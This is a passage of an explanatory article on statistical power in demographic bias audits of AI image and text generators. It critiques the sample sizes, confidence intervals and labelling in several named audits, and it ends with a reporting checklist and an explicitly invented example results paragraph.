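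A sample of 100 images is too small to support some of Gupta and Brown's claims. They list six traditionally female occupations as having a male majority in all four versions, with confidence intervals clearly above 50%. By their own figures, only cleaners (80% to 92% men) meet both conditions. The lowest share of men in any version was 51% for florists and 52% for hair stylists, and 51 men in 100 images gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 61%. For teachers, social workers and librarians, at least one version drew mostly women.

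The 100 images come from five prompt templates with 20 images each. To measure sensitivity to wording, the paper takes the standard deviation of the five templates' shares. On average, this standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3 Medium. But with 20 independent images per template, chance alone could produce up to about 9 points in either version, though shared seeds might lower that figure. So the 9.6 is weak evidence that wording matters, while the 13.3 probably includes a real effect of wording.

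The audit used the same 20 seeds for every template, occupation and model. Its margin of ±1.8 points for each model's 2,000 images doesn't account for this. If the seed explained just 5% of the variation, having only 20 seeds would add a margin of about ±4 points. The rise from 77% men in version 1.5 to 81% in SDXL would then be doubtful, but the fall to 70% in version 3 Medium would still stand out.

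One of the two researchers checked the labelling software on 50 images and disagreed with it on two, which is consistent with an error rate from 1% to 13%. Only about 12 of the 50 images would have shown women. If both mistakes were women labelled as men, the software mislabels about one woman in six, and the hair stylists it labelled as 52% men would actually be 58% women. The overall majority of 76% men would still be large after the same correction.

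The paper reports that all the images had detectable faces, but the software ran with an option that makes it label an image even if it finds no face. All four models generated images 512 pixels wide, half the usual width for SDXL, so the results may not apply to SDXL as people normally use it.

The side comparison with GPT-image-1, which Gupta and Brown label exploratory, has 20 images per occupation, all from one template, so it would usually miss a skew smaller than 30 points. They give GPT-image-1's overall share of men as 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 images, and the figures for the five occupations average 70%. They also chose these occupations because they were the most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion images, which would make almost any other generator look fairer.

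Even so, the comparison supports the narrow claim that GPT-image-1 draws women as firefighters more often than the Stable Diffusion versions do. It drew six women among 20 firefighters. A generator that draws 94% men, the lowest share among the Stable Diffusion versions, would produce at least that many women less than 0.1% of the time. For nurses, the comparison shows no clear difference.

### What pooling can answer

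*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, using 51,300 images. Its main prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic or national groups, two sexes and eight occupations, as in "a Nigerian female lawyer". Each generator drew five images per combination, or 1,120 in all. Software scored how attractive the faces were.

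Five images are too few to show how one generator depicts Nigerian female lawyers. A test would usually detect a difference between two sets of five only if it were about two standard deviations or more. Pooling both sexes and all occupations gives 80 images per group from each generator, enough to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, or 0.7 after a Bonferroni correction for the paper's 162 main tests.

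The sample was large enough for the main result. Two programs scored faces from 27 generators, which gave 54 comparisons between faces from prompts for white and Nigerian people. The white faces scored higher in all 54, and every difference remained significant after the correction. They also scored higher than Black faces in all 54, and 46 of those differences remained significant. These results are averages over eight occupations, so they can't show the skew for one generator in one occupation.

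More images wouldn't show whether the programs' scores match human taste. The scores correlated at only 0.48 to 0.61 with ratings by 550 people. On average, the software scored faces from three recent generators no higher than real photographs for attractiveness, but people rated all three generators' faces as more attractive. Alvero and colleagues therefore rely on the human ratings for claims about what people find attractive. They also tested the software for racial bias by using it to score photographs. With one program, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 points in photographs and 0.61 in generated images, so a constant bias in the scores can't explain all of the gap in generated images.

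The main prompts specify both sex and group, so their images can't be used to measure how often a generator draws women or Black people. Each generator also drew 780 images from prompts that left out one of the three terms. Judging from the totals, 560 of these came from prompts that didn't specify a sex. The share of women among those 560 would have a margin of error of about ±4 points for that set of prompts, and the smallest detectable skew would be 6 points. For a single occupation, with 70 images, the smallest detectable skew would be 17 points.

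### Four images per prompt

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five generators on 151 occupations in English and German. Each generator produced four images for each of 1,057 prompts, for a total of 21,140 images. In English, each occupation had three wordings, and so only 12 images per generator. If each image shows one person, a test on 12 images would usually miss any skew smaller than 37 points.

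The paper mostly reports averages over many occupations, which are far more precise than figures for single occupations. The share of white faces in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images was 68% for English prompts and 97% for German ones. Each figure comes from roughly 2,000 images, so chance can't explain the gap.

The paper's gender bias score is harder to interpret. It averages the distance between the observed share and 50%, and the best generator, DALL·E 3, scored 0.195. If each distance comes from one prompt's four images, a perfectly balanced generator would average 0.188, and one that draws 60% men for every prompt would average 0.202. These averages are too close for the score to distinguish the two generators. Klassert and colleagues also compare the generators with a "random" baseline whose standard deviation is 0.1, and find that none reaches it. The observed share in four images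 from a balanced generator has a standard deviation of 0.25, so even a balanced generator would fail that comparison.

Software excluded images without a clearly visible face, but the paper doesn't report how many. The total of 21,140 is exactly 1,057 × 4 × 5, so it must be the count before exclusions. In a separate part of the study, people compared two generators for bias in 459 contests. They saw at most four images from each, too few to judge a generator's gender balance.

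The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias* is an online tool that generates 15,000 images from any model on the hosting service Replicate and compares them with US demographic data. Every model gets the same test, so users can repeat it when a new version appears. Treated as one random sample, 15,000 images give a margin of ±0.8 percentage points, but the tool's description doesn't give the number of prompts. If the images were split evenly, the margin for each prompt would be up to ±8 points with 100 prompts and up to ±25 with 1,000. A user needs the number of prompts to judge how precise a result for one prompt is.

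### A million personas from one template

Large samples are cheaper for text models, but the largest audit here shows that a large total can guarantee little. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to invent workers in 41 US occupations. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each of GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 per occupation from DeepSeek V3.1. These counts add up to about 1.27 million profiles, but the paper reports over 1.5 million.

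Much of the design is sound. Every request used a new session, and the researchers discarded and replaced less than 1% of the responses. The models filled in the gender and ethnicity fields themselves, so no separate labeller could make mistakes. With 10,000 profiles, the margin of error for one occupation is ±1 percentage point. Women made up 59% to 100% of the invented chefs, depending on the model, compared with 23% of real US chefs.

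Every profile in the audit came from one template, "Generate a profile for:" followed by the occupation and "in the United States". A single template gives no information about how much the demographic shares vary with wording, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the broader claim that GPT-4 generally portrays chefs as women. Even ten million more profiles from this template wouldn't help. van der Linden and colleagues limit their findings to this way of prompting. Asking for a story that doesn't require the model to state a gender might give different shares.

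Even the direction of the average gender skew depends on the analysis. In a regression on all four models' results, women are 6.1 points below their workforce share in a typical occupation. In separate regressions for each model, they are 6.9 to 10.7 points above it for three models and 7.6 points below it for Gemini. Both analyses use the same profiles, so the disagreement comes from the statistical method, not from chance in the sampling.

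With very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the skew matters more. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) compares the apparent ethnicity of surnames that three language models invented when attributing academic papers to authors with that of 715,837 unique surnames in a dataset. It concludes that the invented names closely mirror the dataset because Cramér's V was only 0.031 to 0.035. But English and other Western names appeared at 1.5 to 1.6 times their share in the dataset. They make up 15% of the unique surnames, so if the ratio refers to those, their share among invented names was about 23%, which an auditor with a tolerance of 5 points would call a skew.

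### Thirty chief executives

A small sample can be enough to detect an extreme skew. For *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), Zheng, He and colleagues collected 51,840 texts from six language models, but only 30 for each combination of model, country or region, role, text format and type of prompt. A test on 30 outputs usually detects a skew only if it is at least 25 percentage points.

For chief executives in the United States, the share of women ranged from 77% to 100% across the six models. The lowest figure, 23 women in 30, has a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 88%. This excludes both 50% and 33%, the actual share of US chief executives who are women. Zheng and colleagues highlight this role among many, which could exaggerate the skew. But if each model produced women half the time, the probability that all six would produce at least 23 women in 30 is less than one in a quadrillion.

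Thirty outputs are much less useful for ranking the models. Comparing 23 women in 30 with 30 in 30 gives a P value of about 1%, which isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 pairs of models.

Labelling can also shrink the usable sample. The software in this audit labels a character's race, religion or sexual orientation only if the text states it. In the worst combination, it could label only 3.3% of the outputs, which is too few to interpret that combination alone. Zheng and colleagues also calculated the overall scores that chance would produce if the models matched the reference exactly. The upper limits were 0.031 to 0.033, and the actual scores were 0.508 to 0.606, so chance explains very little of the measured skew.

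Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 outputs per model, though 20 would have been enough to detect the skew in most of the models. They told language models to write image prompts in which 49.5% of the people were men, and four of the five models in their gender table produced between 0% and 3.1% men. The fifth, DeepSeek, produced 51.9%, which doesn't differ significantly from the target even with 1,000 outputs.

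*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked image generators for products "for women", "for elderly" and so on, with 20 images per request. In 26.6% of the combinations of object, generator and group, all 20 images had the same value for some attribute, as with rose gold laptops for women. If the attribute was chosen in advance, 20 matching images give 95% confidence that the generator produces that value at least 86% of the time.

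This table compares the audits of people. The last column assumes independent outputs and a test against equal shares.

| Audit | Total outputs | Outputs behind one figure | Smallest skew usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Newer Is Not Fairer* | 8,000 | 100 per occupation and model | 14 points |
| Its GPT-image-1 comparison | 100 | 20 per occupation | 30 points |
| Alvero and colleagues | 51,300 | 560 per generator with no sex specified | 6 points |
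| Klassert and colleagues | 21,140 | 12 per occupation and model in English | 37 points |
| University of Virginia | 15,000 per model | 15,000 for an overall share | 1 point |
| van der Linden and colleagues | 1.27 million | 10,000 per occupation for most models | 1.4 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 51,840 | 30 per combination | 25 points |

### Developers' own reports

A developer's report needs the same checks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator built into GPT-4o. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, the addendum compares this generator with DALL·E 3 on gender distribution and entropy, and GPT-4o's generator produces more varied people.

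Small samples lower the measured entropy, so a reader needs to know the number of images per prompt for both generators before accepting the ranking. These numbers should come from the system card, not from a summary.

Some safety tests in system cards don't measure demographic skew. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes an automated evaluation with prompts designed to produce images that break the company's rules. The pass rate on such a test can't show how often the generator draws women when someone asks for a doctor, no matter how many prompts the test includes.

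### What to report

Smith and colleagues accept that an exploratory study may name an ideal without setting a tolerance. If a paper claims that a generator is fair, they expect a tolerance fixed in advance and an allowance for uncertainty. For either kind of study, readers need:

- the claim, the reference distribution and any tolerance, with the date when the auditor fixed them
- the model version, access route, settings and dates of the requests
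- every prompt, with its number of outputs and seeds
- the count for each group and prompt
- the number of refused, discarded and unlabelled outputs
- the labeller's error rates for each group, and the size of the check
- the interval, the method behind it, and whether it covers other prompts
- the number of tests and the rule for stopping

A results paragraph for an invented audit of 400 images could read:

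> The audit team sent the prompt "a photo of a doctor" to Generator X, version 2.1, between 2 and 4 November 2026, with default settings and a new session and seed for each request. As planned, the team stopped at 400 usable images, which took 412 requests. The generator refused five requests, and seven images showed no single clear face. Two people labelled perceived gender independently and agreed on 391 images. A third person decided the other nine. The images showed 152 women and 248 men, or 38.0% women (95% Wilson interval 33.4% to 42.8%). Before sampling, the team had chosen equal shares as the reference and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The whole interval is below 45%, so the skew exceeds the tolerance. Counting the 12 missing images as all men or all women would change the observed share of women to 36.9% or 39.8%. The team ran no other tests. The result applies to this prompt,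 version and settings, and may not hold for other prompts for a doctor.
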